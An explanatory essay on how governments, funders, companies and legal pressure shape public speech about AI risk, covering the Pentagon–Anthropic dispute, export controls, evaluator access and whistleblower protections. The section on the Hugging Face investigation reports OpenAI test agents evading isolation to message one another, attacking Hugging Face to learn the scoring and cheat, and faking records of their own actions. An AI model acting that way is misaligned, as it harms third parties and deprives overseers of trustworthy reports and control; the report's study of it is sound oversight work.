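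On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the new terms. He threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" if it refused, a designation meant to keep saboteurs out of military computer systems. He also threatened to do almost the opposite, by declaring the company essential to national security and compelling it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. A little over an hour later Hegseth accused it of "arrogance and betrayal", announced the designation, and said that no military contractor could do any business with it.

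Within hours OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. Sam Altman said it included principles against domestic mass surveillance and in favour of human responsibility for the use of force. Anthropic's defenders thought this showed that the department objected to the company more than to the limits, but OpenAI had accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording that Anthropic refused. Altman later admitted that the hurried deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added more detailed language on surveillance.

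### Two courts on whether it was retaliation

The department gave its formal reasons in a memo by Emil Michael, an under secretary. Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He said the risk had grown because the company insisted on terms stricter than the law, wanted an "approval role" in operations and had questioned how the military used Claude. He also cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

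Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the sanctions in March and ruled on 27 August that they were unlawful retaliation for speech. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from continuing to speak, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government then had to show that it would have imposed the sanctions anyway, and Lin found that it had failed to show this.

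Anthropic had kept the two restrictions throughout its work with the department, which had given it a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. Lin found no mention of a supply chain risk before the dispute reached the press. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a contract, which is hard to reconcile with suspecting Anthropic of sabotage. By August the government had also backed away from its claim that Anthropic could access models it had already delivered.

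On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled 2–1 for the government under the other law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the opinion. The majority read this law as covering anyone who might manipulate a product so that it fails, whatever the motive, and thought Anthropic could do so when training each new version of Claude. It agreed that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected speech, but concluded that the department had excluded the company for its "refusal to assent to a contract term". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

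Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the ruling lets the Pentagon continue removing Claude from its systems. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeal court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

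The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because Lin was also judging the president's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors. A disagreement over contract terms explains why the Pentagon might stop buying Claude, but not why Hegseth would bar a firm that sells boots to the army from using Claude for its payroll. The penalty was also far larger than the contract. The 2025 agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year, while Anthropic estimated that the full sanctions would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. Anthropic had an interest in a high estimate, but the government did not rebut it.

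Lin's argument from timing is weaker. She stressed that the sanctions came a day after Amodei's public statement, but Hegseth had set the deadline two days before the statement. He would have acted on 27 February whether the statement had angered him or he was just carrying out his threat. The best evidence of retaliation is Michael's memo, which treats criticism in the press as a reason to distrust the company. Both the contract and the company's public statements seem to have mattered, and the statements probably helped turn a lost contract into a much wider ban.

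### The June export controls

On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before any foreign person could use its two most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called this use of export controls on AI models unprecedented. Anthropic could not reliably separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for everyone, three days after Fable 5 went on sale.

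Officials said they feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, meaning bypass their safeguards. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told lawmakers the order was based on an assessment of the risks of spreading the model. He would neither confirm nor deny a newspaper report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House beforehand. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the letter and had not needed to.

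Anthropic disagreed within hours. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it said officials had described one narrow technique, and only verbally. The technique amounted to asking the model to read code and fix its flaws, which other public models could also do. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government had not explained why it had singled out Anthropic, and that some people suspected the directive was a continuation of the Pentagon dispute.

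The government's later actions fit a worry about capabilities better than they fit revenge. After two weeks it let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos. According to SecurityBrief US, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless coding work more often. Lutnick then withdrew the controls, and Fable returned on 1 July. A government that wanted to punish Anthropic for its opinions would have had little reason to accept a technical fix.

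A third possible motive is Amodei's refusal to cooperate. According to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, he had resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily. If so, officials may have been responding to that as much as to the jailbreak. Without published reasons, outsiders cannot tell how much each mattered.

### GPT-5.6 and the secret testing framework

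Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. OpenAI agreed. Because OpenAI was not in a public fight with the administration, the request supports the official explanation that Washington had begun to worry about powerful models in general. Critics can still point out that the government ordered Anthropic but only asked OpenAI, though it had no need to order a company that had already agreed.

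An executive order in June set up a framework that lets developers give the government a model up to 30 days before release. The framework is called voluntary, but Kessler told lawmakers that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal" to limit models whose makers ignored it. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

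Officials have good reason to keep the test questions secret, because a developer could train a model to pass them and an attacker could learn which tricks work. Those reasons don't apply to the rest of the framework, such as who makes the decisions, how long a review may last and what would delay a release. A company that doesn't know these things may avoid annoying anyone who could influence the decision, much as TEPCO may have avoided the word "meltdown" without the government directly asking it to.

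### The request to pause cryptography research

In early December 2026 the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. Any further work would go to a small team that coordinated with the agency. The companies did not announce a pause in their joint statement of 5 December on weaknesses in internet encryption. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

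The safety case for secrecy is stronger here than in any of the other disputes. A working method for breaking encryption would help thieves whether its publisher supported or opposed the government. Thieves would have years to use it, because banks, hospitals and phone makers need that long to replace their encryption.

Stopping the research is harder to justify than delaying publication. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favoured careful disclosure but opposed slowing the work, since nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. The NSA also has a conflict of interest. It helps protect American communications and intercepts foreign ones, so it can benefit from a weakness that nobody repairs.

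In 1977 an NSA employee warned an engineering association that presenting cryptography papers at its conferences might break export law. Martin Hellman of Stanford University presented his students' work anyway, and the public research of those years became the basis of secure online shopping. The precedent applies only partly to the AI companies, because Hellman and his students were mainly inventing new codes, while the companies have found weaknesses in codes people already rely on.

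### Renaming the safety institutes

Governments also control the words their own experts use. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the institute's work would not change. In June 2025 Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that "censorship and regulations" had been imposed in the name of national security.

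Wired had already reported in March 2025 that the American institute had sent its research partners a revised agreement. It dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills expected of partners and asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". The administration presented such changes as correcting political bias under its predecessor. Critics thought the changes would discourage research on discrimination.

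The British change seems to have had little effect on work about extreme risks. In July 2025 the renamed institute launched a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under human control, though it had stopped focusing on bias. The American instructions are more worrying because they went to outside researchers, who had a reason to describe their projects differently to stay in the programme. The NIH grant applicants who removed "red flag" words faced a similar choice. If an author retitles a study of discrimination "model reliability", it may still be published, but people searching for work on fairness will probably miss it.

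### What is known about China

There is much less evidence about pressure on Chinese developers. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and the most influential services must pass a security assessment. These rules govern what chatbots write and don't directly restrict what developers say about risk, but a company that needs the state's approval has an obvious reason to speak carefully.

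In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. The Information reported travel restrictions on some DeepSeek employees. Both reports relied on unnamed sources. The main fear seems to have been that travellers would reveal technical secrets, but the restrictions could still affect what the world hears about risk, since engineers who stay at home have fewer chances to discuss it with foreign colleagues.

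Some Chinese experts do warn publicly about AI. Andrew Yao, a prominent computer scientist at Tsinghua University, has signed joint statements with Western scientists about catastrophic risks. In November 2025 Chen Deli, a DeepSeek researcher, told a government-backed conference that AI might eventually take over most human work and that he was pessimistic about its effect on society. These warnings were about the technology and did not criticise the Chinese government.

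Nobody working on AI in China is publicly known to have been punished for warning about its risks. But researchers there have the example of Li Wenliang, a doctor whom police in Wuhan reprimanded in January 2020 for telling colleagues about a dangerous new virus, which turned out to cause Covid-19. Because China has so little independent reporting, the lack of a known AI case is only weak evidence that researchers are free to speak.

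### Did the sanctions change what Anthropic said?

If the US government meant to silence Anthropic, it did not succeed.

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic or Amodei said | What the government was doing |
|---|---|---|
| January | Called for "bright red lines" against abuses of AI by democracies | Negotiating over Claude |
| 26 February | Said the company "cannot in good conscience" accept the Pentagon's terms | Preparing to act on its deadline |
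| 5 March | Said it would sue, and apologised for the tone of a leaked memo | Had just sent the formal designation |
| 12 June | Said the export order was not transparent, fair or based on technical facts | Had issued the order that afternoon |
| 30 June | Promised to "scale up our government collaboration" | Lifting the export controls |
| September | Called for slower AI development | Defending the Pentagon's sanctions in court |
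| November | Proposed a law to slow the most advanced AI | Still defending them |

In his November essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", Amodei asked for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. He also proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposed a general pause. David Sacks responded by repeating his charge of regulatory capture, which is criticism rather than a reprisal.

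The government told Lin that Anthropic "continues to speak freely" and that its valuation had risen. Lin replied that this reflected the protection of her injunction, which had suspended the sanctions since March. Anthropic's conduct therefore shows how a rich company speaks when a court shields it from most of the penalty. A small developer that could not pay for two lawsuits might behave very differently.

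The later calls also differ from the speech that preceded the sanctions. In February Amodei refused to give the government something it wanted and criticised how it might use AI. In September and November he asked it to take more power over AI companies, and in September the leaders of Anthropic's biggest rivals supported him. A fairer test would count how often Anthropic's leaders criticised military and surveillance uses of AI in the six months before 27 February and the six months after, leaving out court papers. If those criticisms became rarer while general warnings continued, the sanctions may have changed what Anthropic's leaders spoke about without reducing how much they said.

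Amodei has shown some signs of softening. In the leaked memo, he had called the safeguards in OpenAI's Pentagon deal "safety theater" and accused both parties of lying. He apologised for the tone after the memo appeared in the press. He may simply have regretted it, since he wrote the memo to his own staff on the day of the sanctions. He did not give up either of the two restrictions.

The change of tone in June is clearer. Within three weeks Anthropic went from disputing the export order to promising that officials could test its models before release. An administration source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the company "has worked positively with the government". Bove pointed out that open hostility could have interfered with Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public. The substance changed less. Government testers had examined Fable before its launch, and in its protest of 12 June Anthropic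 said the government should be able to block unsafe releases if a law set out a fair process.

On 24 February, the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, Anthropic published a new safety policy that dropped its earlier promise to stop training stronger models if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. This apparent concession probably had nothing to do with the Pentagon. Hegseth had asked for something else, and Anthropic must have drafted most of the policy before the meeting. Its executives blamed competition and the lack of regulation for the change.

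### Other companies

More than 100 business customers asked Anthropic what consequences they might face for doing business with it, and one partner switched to a rival's model for a contract with the US drug regulator. These customers were worried about their own contracts, whether or not they agreed with Anthropic's opinions. But their reaction shows other developers how expensive a public argument with the government can be.

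Hegseth told Amodei in February that the department's other suppliers had never raised such concerns. Google later signed a Pentagon deal that led Alex Turner to resign from Google DeepMind. Google may have feared being treated like Anthropic, or it may have wanted the business on those terms all along.

Some people in the industry objected openly. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that the sanctions threatened to "chill open deliberation" about the technology's dangers. Trade associations including TechNet (2026) argued in the appeal court that the government's actions threatened their members' freedom of speech. Microsoft filed a brief in its own name. The sanctions did not stop these objectors from speaking publicly, but most of them did so in groups, which is safer than being the only supplier to object. The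 court papers would not include a company that shared Anthropic's doubts about autonomous weapons but decided in March to keep them to itself.

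## Are outside researchers and evaluators freer to speak?

An AI company cannot fire outside professors, safety testers or campaigners. But many professors have taken money from the industry, testers need a company's permission to examine its unreleased models, and small campaign groups cannot easily afford a legal fight with an AI company.

### Professors and industry money

For *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Abdalla and Abdalla searched the websites and CVs of 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto for links to 14 large technology companies. They could determine the direct funding of 149 professors, of whom 77 (52%) had received a grant or award from at least one of the companies. When they also counted past jobs, internships and funding for doctoral study, 125 of 148 (84%) had some tie to one.

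The other professors had published too little to classify, so the share of all 267 who had received a direct grant could be anywhere from 29%, if none of the unclassified professors had received one, to 73%, if all of them had.

Among professors who had written about the ethics of AI, 19 of 33 (58%) had received direct funding. The share was the same for AI professors in general (48 of 83), so these figures are not evidence that companies singled out people who study AI's harms. They also measure only exposure to industry money, so a professor who interned at Google 20 years ago counts as having a tie even if the internship never affected a paper.

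Abdalla and Abdalla used the tobacco industry to explain how money could affect research. The industry's research council funded much sound science, but the lawyers who controlled the grants refused proposals that acknowledged nicotine was addictive. They preferred to fund research into other explanations for lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds. A scientist could report such a study honestly and still help to mislead the public, because nobody had funded the more important research.

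Abdalla and Abdalla think technology companies' money can steer research in the same way without anyone intending it, because applicants choose questions they expect the funder to like. They acknowledge that they cannot prove intent, that the four universities they studied are unusually prestigious, and that technology has done far more good than tobacco.

Newer figures mostly measure where AI researchers work. In 2023 Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson reported in *Science* that about 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. A professor who takes no company money may therefore still want companies to hire her students.

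In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that industry also shapes the evidence lawmakers see. For example, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, and the company never published a report on what went wrong. If lawmakers wait for strong published evidence before they regulate, they will tend to neglect whatever companies keep to themselves.

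Casper and colleagues single out a 2024 article by 17 researchers that asked for a high standard of evidence before any far-reaching regulation. Five of the 17, including a vice-president of AI research at Meta and several founders of AI firms, had company positions that the article did not disclose. A later note said some of them had unlisted affiliations, without saying which.

Readers should have been told about those positions, but the positions don't prove that the five were insincere. Fei-Fei Li, one of them, later helped lead the group behind the California report that asked developers to disclose more. Asking for more evidence can also be reasonable if the people asking, unlike the tobacco companies, don't already have the answer.

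Casper and colleagues also apply the funding figures too broadly when they write that the large majority of computer science academics have taken money from big technology companies or worked for them. Abdalla and Abdalla had warned against generalising from four elite universities.

Researchers who apply to Google for funding have a reason to play down the danger of AI, but some other funders create the opposite pressure. Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, is one of the largest funders of work on catastrophic AI risk. It makes those grants because it takes the risk seriously, which gives applicants a reason to stress the danger.

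### "Keep it quiet"

AI researchers once worried that talk of danger would cost the whole field its funding. They had reason to worry, because the field had already been through "AI winters" in the 1970s and 1980s, when funders lost patience with unmet promises. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) records an argument he calls "Keep it Quiet", that public discussion of AI's dangers could drive away research money, invite regulation and bring on another winter. He also reports that after a paper appeared on deliberately malicious AI, senior researchers contacted its authors with worries about its effect on funding.

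Yampolskiy doesn't name the senior researchers or say how many there were, and he is a committed participant in the debate who calls some of his opponents deniers. His account shows that senior researchers made the argument, but not how many people acted on it. Their prediction proved wrong, since investment in AI rose enormously in the same years that prominent researchers began to warn of extinction. But a young researcher in 2016 could not have known that, and may have dropped the subject to protect her colleagues' grants as well as her own.

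### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks found a way to message one another, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

OpenAI invited outsiders to examine what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices by two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another safety organisation. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

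At first they had about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had selected. They pointed out gaps, and OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied more. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. To check for missing material, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded they had the vast majority of the relevant activity.

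The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the main model, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers. The agreement excluded the three questions the public would probably care about most: whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach went, and whether the company had investigated and responded well. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information. The private version of the report had more than 100 word-for-word extracts from the models' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the rest.

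The published report was unflattering, describing agents that faked records of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts. METR said that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

In a footnote, however, METR acknowledged that its work relies on good relationships with companies. The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and wrote that "these considerations impacted judgment calls we made" in drafting, editing and agreeing on redactions. They stood by their conclusions. Evaluators rarely say in print that pressure affected how they reported a risk, and these investigators deserve credit for doing so, since readers could not have deduced it from the text. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt,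 2026), a short summary for Redwood's readers, lists the limits on the investigation's scope but omits this admission.

### Senator Blumenthal's objection

On 9 September Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Sam Altman, citing a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the audit and allowed data from only one week. He asked what OpenAI had withheld from METR and Redwood, and whether the two groups had seen complete logs. He also cited other researchers who had found nearly 20,000 posts by AI agents, apparently OpenAI's, on an abandoned German website.

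OpenAI had already given METR its reasons for the dates, 26 June to 13 July. It said that on 26 June a model first gained administrator access to the software store the agents misused, and that the last significant attack on Hugging Face came on 13 July. Hugging Face's account supports the end date. Nearly all the records the investigators read were from 7 July or later, so "a single week" fairly describes the evidence, but not the agreed period.

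The dates make sense for a study of one attack but are too narrow to show whether the attack was part of a pattern. OpenAI's staff had disclosed at a security conference that agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and had broken into more of the company's own systems after 13 July, but no independent investigator checked that account.

Blumenthal had an interest too, because he was promoting a bill to require such audits. His complaint about scope is stronger than his suggestion that OpenAI refused to hand over information, since the investigators said the company had been forthcoming and had provided extra data when asked.

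OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on the same day as METR's report, says the outside assessment informed its analysis. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and the agreement did not cover checking its claims. A reader who saw the two reports together could easily have thought METR had reviewed OpenAI's.

### Better access, with conditions

The incident strengthened the case for letting evaluators work inside companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. But evaluators who work inside a company must accept its terms.

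Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic's earlier terms allowed the company to veto their review for METR or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team would have access much like an employee's. Anthropic gave up its veto over the team's reports but could still require narrow redactions. The six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

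METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers advance faster. That is a legitimate reason for secrecy, but outsiders can't check how well it justifies each redaction. METR was allowed to say that Anthropic had made redactions, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

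Anthropic therefore cut more under the generous terms than under the strict ones. This is probably because the earlier reviewers had read only a risk report, while the team inside the company saw far more that a rival would want. Greater access makes an evaluator's conclusions better informed, but readers may have to take more of them on trust.

METR used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but said those models may already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

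In September, Altman promised evaluators "employee level" access to OpenAI as well. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Each organization works on agreed questions and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

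NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called OpenAI's safety programme much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomed the programme and praised the choice of assessors, but agreed that it fell short.

| Arrangement | What the evaluators can see | What the company can do to the report | What the evaluators can say about the limits |
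|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face investigation, July–August | Records that OpenAI supplied on seven agreed questions | Redact any non-public information | The scope and terms, and whether important cuts remain unexplained |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Nearly what an employee can see | Redact sensitive information, but not veto the report | Whether Anthropic made cuts and whether findings depended on them |
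| Four assessors at OpenAI, from November | Material within each agreed scope | Redact confidential information and request delays | In Apollo's case, the conditions and limitations of its work |

Delaying a report can do as much harm as redacting it. If an evaluator finished a report with worrying findings a week before a model's launch and agreed to wait a month to publish it, customers would be using the model before they could read the warning.

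### What employees tell reviewers

Evaluators also depend on what a company's staff are willing to tell them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) discusses outside checks on whether a developer follows its own safety rules, and lists reasons employees might withhold or alter what they tell a reviewer. They may fear retaliation from managers or colleagues, or think speaking up will change nothing. Staff whose pay depends on a successful launch may protect one another by keeping quiet. Some will worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement or creating evidence that the company knew of a danger and ignored it.

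Homewood and colleagues drew mostly on research into auditing and other industries, so they show what could happen at an AI company rather than how often it does. They also cite evidence of the opposite effect, where employees tell an outside reviewer about problems they have kept from senior management. Which effect is stronger may depend on recent events. For example, OpenAI's dismissal of its technical contact for METR, whatever the reason, could easily make his former colleagues more guarded.

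An outside auditor that wants to keep a large client may judge it too leniently, especially if the auditor is small and relies on a few clients. METR refuses payment from OpenAI but still needs the company to invite it back.

### Subpoenas to campaign groups

Campaign groups don't need a company's grants or permission, since they mostly work from public information. But in 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) to at least seven non-profits that had criticised it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a small group, said a sheriff's deputy delivered his at home while he and his wife were having dinner. OpenAI sought his private messages about SB 53, the California safety law that Encode had supported. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said OpenAI wanted a list of the journalists, congressional offices and former employees his group had spoken to about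 the company's restructuring.

Elon Musk was suing OpenAI to stop that restructuring. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company found it suspicious that several groups began opposing the change after Musk sued. Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case. OpenAI wanted to know who was funding its critics and whether they were working together. Encode and the Midas Project both said Musk was not funding them.

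OpenAI could reasonably ask whether a rival was secretly paying for a campaign. But messages about a state safety law are much harder to connect with Musk's lawsuit, and demanding a list of the journalists and former employees a group has talked to could frighten its sources. Joshua Achiam, who worked on OpenAI's mission, publicly criticised the subpoenas "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career".

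TechCrunch reported in October 2025 that many non-profit leaders it approached would speak only anonymously, to protect their groups from retaliation. That suggests a chilling effect, but TechCrunch didn't say how many leaders it had asked or what they would otherwise have said. David Sacks had also attacked supporters of AI regulation that week, so some may have been more afraid of the government than of OpenAI. Calvin and Johnston responded by publicising the subpoenas, which drew more attention to their criticisms.

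### Money, access or legal exposure?

On this evidence, dependence on access distorts what outsiders say more than funding or subpoenas do. The funding studies show that many academics have been exposed to industry money, but they don't identify any findings that someone changed because of it. The subpoenas frightened people, but the best-known recipients spoke out more afterward. Only people who depend on access have said that concern for their relationship with companies influenced what they published.

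Better data could change this ranking. Funding may influence professors years earlier, when they choose what to study, and leave no draft to compare. METR's problem is also easier to see than anyone else's because METR is candid about it. Still, a professor refused a grant by Google can apply to a government or a foundation, and a campaigner can raise money for a lawyer. An evaluator whom OpenAI stops inviting has no other way to examine OpenAI's unreleased models.

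## What has protected individuals who spoke out, and do AI workers have it?

An evaluator who offends an AI company may lose access to its models, but an employee can lose a salary, shares and a career. People in other fields have faced similar risks, and some of their protections have existed long enough for researchers to study their effects.

### Canada's federal scientists

In 2007 Canada's environment department began requiring its scientists to get approval from communications staff before speaking to journalists. Several other departments copied the rule. Kristi Miller, a government fisheries scientist, could not publicly discuss salmon research she had already published in *Science*.

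The Professional Institute of the Public Service of Canada (PIPSC), the union for most federal scientists, surveyed its members in June 2013. In PIPSC's *The Big Chill* (2013), 90% of respondents said they could not speak freely to the media about their work. This "muzzling" became an issue in the 2015 election, and that November the new government announced that scientists could talk to journalists. The union repeated its survey in 2017, and its report *Defrosting Public Science* compares the two sets of results.

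| What respondents reported | 2013 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Could not speak freely to the media about their work | 90% | 53% |
| Could not speak out about a harmful departmental decision without fear of censure or retaliation | 86% | 73% |
| Public relations staff or managers had stopped them from answering a question | 37% (in five years) | 20% (since 2015) |
| Knew of cases where their department had withheld information and left a misleading impression | 48% | 29% |

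Scientists' sense that they were allowed to speak improved much more than their confidence that they could safely criticise a decision. A minister can give permission in one announcement, but a scientist who fears a manager needs to see how that manager behaves. One respondent said their director "seems to not have gotten the memo".

The fall from 37% to 20% is weak evidence of improvement, because the earlier question covered five years and the later one less than two. Spread evenly over time, the figures come to about 7% of respondents a year before the change of government and more than 10% a year after it. Both surveys also had low response rates (26% in 2013 and 18.5% in 2017), and scientists with a grievance had more reason to reply.

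The union also won a clause in its members' contracts. The Government of Canada's *Research (RE)*, the collective agreement for federal researchers, gives them the right "to express themselves on science and their research" without being official spokespeople, as long as they respect the public service's code of ethics. The government has to negotiate with the union to remove the clause, so it is harder to undo than an announcement. The government backed the clause with a model policy in 2018, but some of the people who developed the policy admitted to the National Observer that a future government could easily revoke it.

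The 2017 survey can't show whether the clause worked, because it ran from 29 May to 27 June and the government and the union had signed the agreements only on 15 May and 1 June that year. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from the change of government and its announcements. There is little later evidence. *Achievements, challenges, and future directions* (2026), from the Office of the Chief Science Advisor, reports that all 25 departments that need a scientific integrity policy now have one, but 21 had no approved plan for measuring its effect.

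Some researchers still fear speaking out. The Conversation's *Canadian scientists are still being muzzled and that risks undermining climate policy* describes two surveys of 741 environmental researchers in government, universities and industry. Almost half said they limited what they told the public and policymakers because they feared a backlash or harm to their careers. The true share may be lower, because researchers who had suffered interference were probably more willing to take part. Among those who had heard of the government's integrity policies, about half credited them with improvements.

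The right to speak also has a limit that matters for AI. Under the Government of Canada's *Model Policy on Scientific Integrity* (2026), scientists can give an interview without approval and tell their manager afterwards. But a draft paper that comments on federal policy needs a manager's approval, which can be refused because of what the paper says. A toxicologist could therefore tell a reporter that a pesticide kills bees, but would need permission to publish a paper recommending a ban.

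### NASA's rules after the Hansen affair

NASA's 2006 media policy allows employees to talk to journalists about their work. They must tell their supervisor and the press office beforehand if possible, and the agency encourages them to have a press officer present. Press officers may improve the writing of a news release but may not change its data or meaning. Scientists can give personal opinions outside their official field if they make clear that they are not speaking for NASA.

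The Government Accountability Project's *Analysis of NASA's Recently Released Media Policy* appeared the next day. The group, which supports whistleblowers, welcomed the policy's recognition of personal views but found six gaps in it. For example, officials still had to clear information before its release and could delay it until it was out of date, and staff could not make anonymous disclosures. The group's legal director thought James Hansen could still face "dire consequences" under the new rules.

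Many scientists did not understand their rights. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed researchers at NASA and two other agencies. GAO (2007) reported that almost half were unsure whether they could give personal views on the policy implications of their research. GAO's *Federal Research* (2009) found that about a third of NASA's researchers knew they could appeal if the agency blocked a release, and only 8% were familiar with the process.

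The share of respondents who said NASA had refused a request for non-technical reasons rose from 7% in 2007 to 12% in 2009. The increase doesn't show that the policy made things worse, because respondents were looking back over five years, and both five-year periods included the interference of 2004 to 2006. In the same survey, 85% said NASA generally supported the release of research.

In May 2007 NASA also turned a senior job in its headquarters press office from a political appointment into a career post. This may have helped more than the written policy because it reduced the number of people with a political reason to interfere, while a right to speak helps only scientists who are brave enough to use it.

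### What AI companies promise their staff

AI workers have nothing as strong as the Canadian clause. After the dispute over its exit agreements, OpenAI published a policy in October 2024 on how staff can raise concerns, including through an anonymous hotline. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared seven AI companies and found that only OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy in full. Such policies mainly cover complaints made internally or to the authorities, while a Canadian government scientist can speak directly to journalists.

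Anthropic's safety policy of October 2024 promised not to use non-disparagement clauses in a way that could discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. Google DeepMind's British contracts still forbid current staff to criticise the company. But a promise like Anthropic's does not protect critics from losing their jobs, and a company can rewrite its own policy, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its commitment to pause training. Few AI researchers have a union that could make such promises binding.

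A clear rule would also help staff who don't want to criticise anyone. If OpenAI listed the kinds of material safety staff could share with outside experts without asking permission, a researcher in Tomek Korbak's position would know whether a message to METR was allowed. Outsiders could also judge a later dismissal against the list.

### How pilots came to report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an instruction about their approach, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had a similar incident that October, and the airline told the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), that the wording confused its pilots. The FAA "didn't know what to do with the information", according to Linda Connell, who later ran the reporting system that followed. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and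 pilots, says the FAA set up its own reporting programme in 1975 and received no reports in six months.

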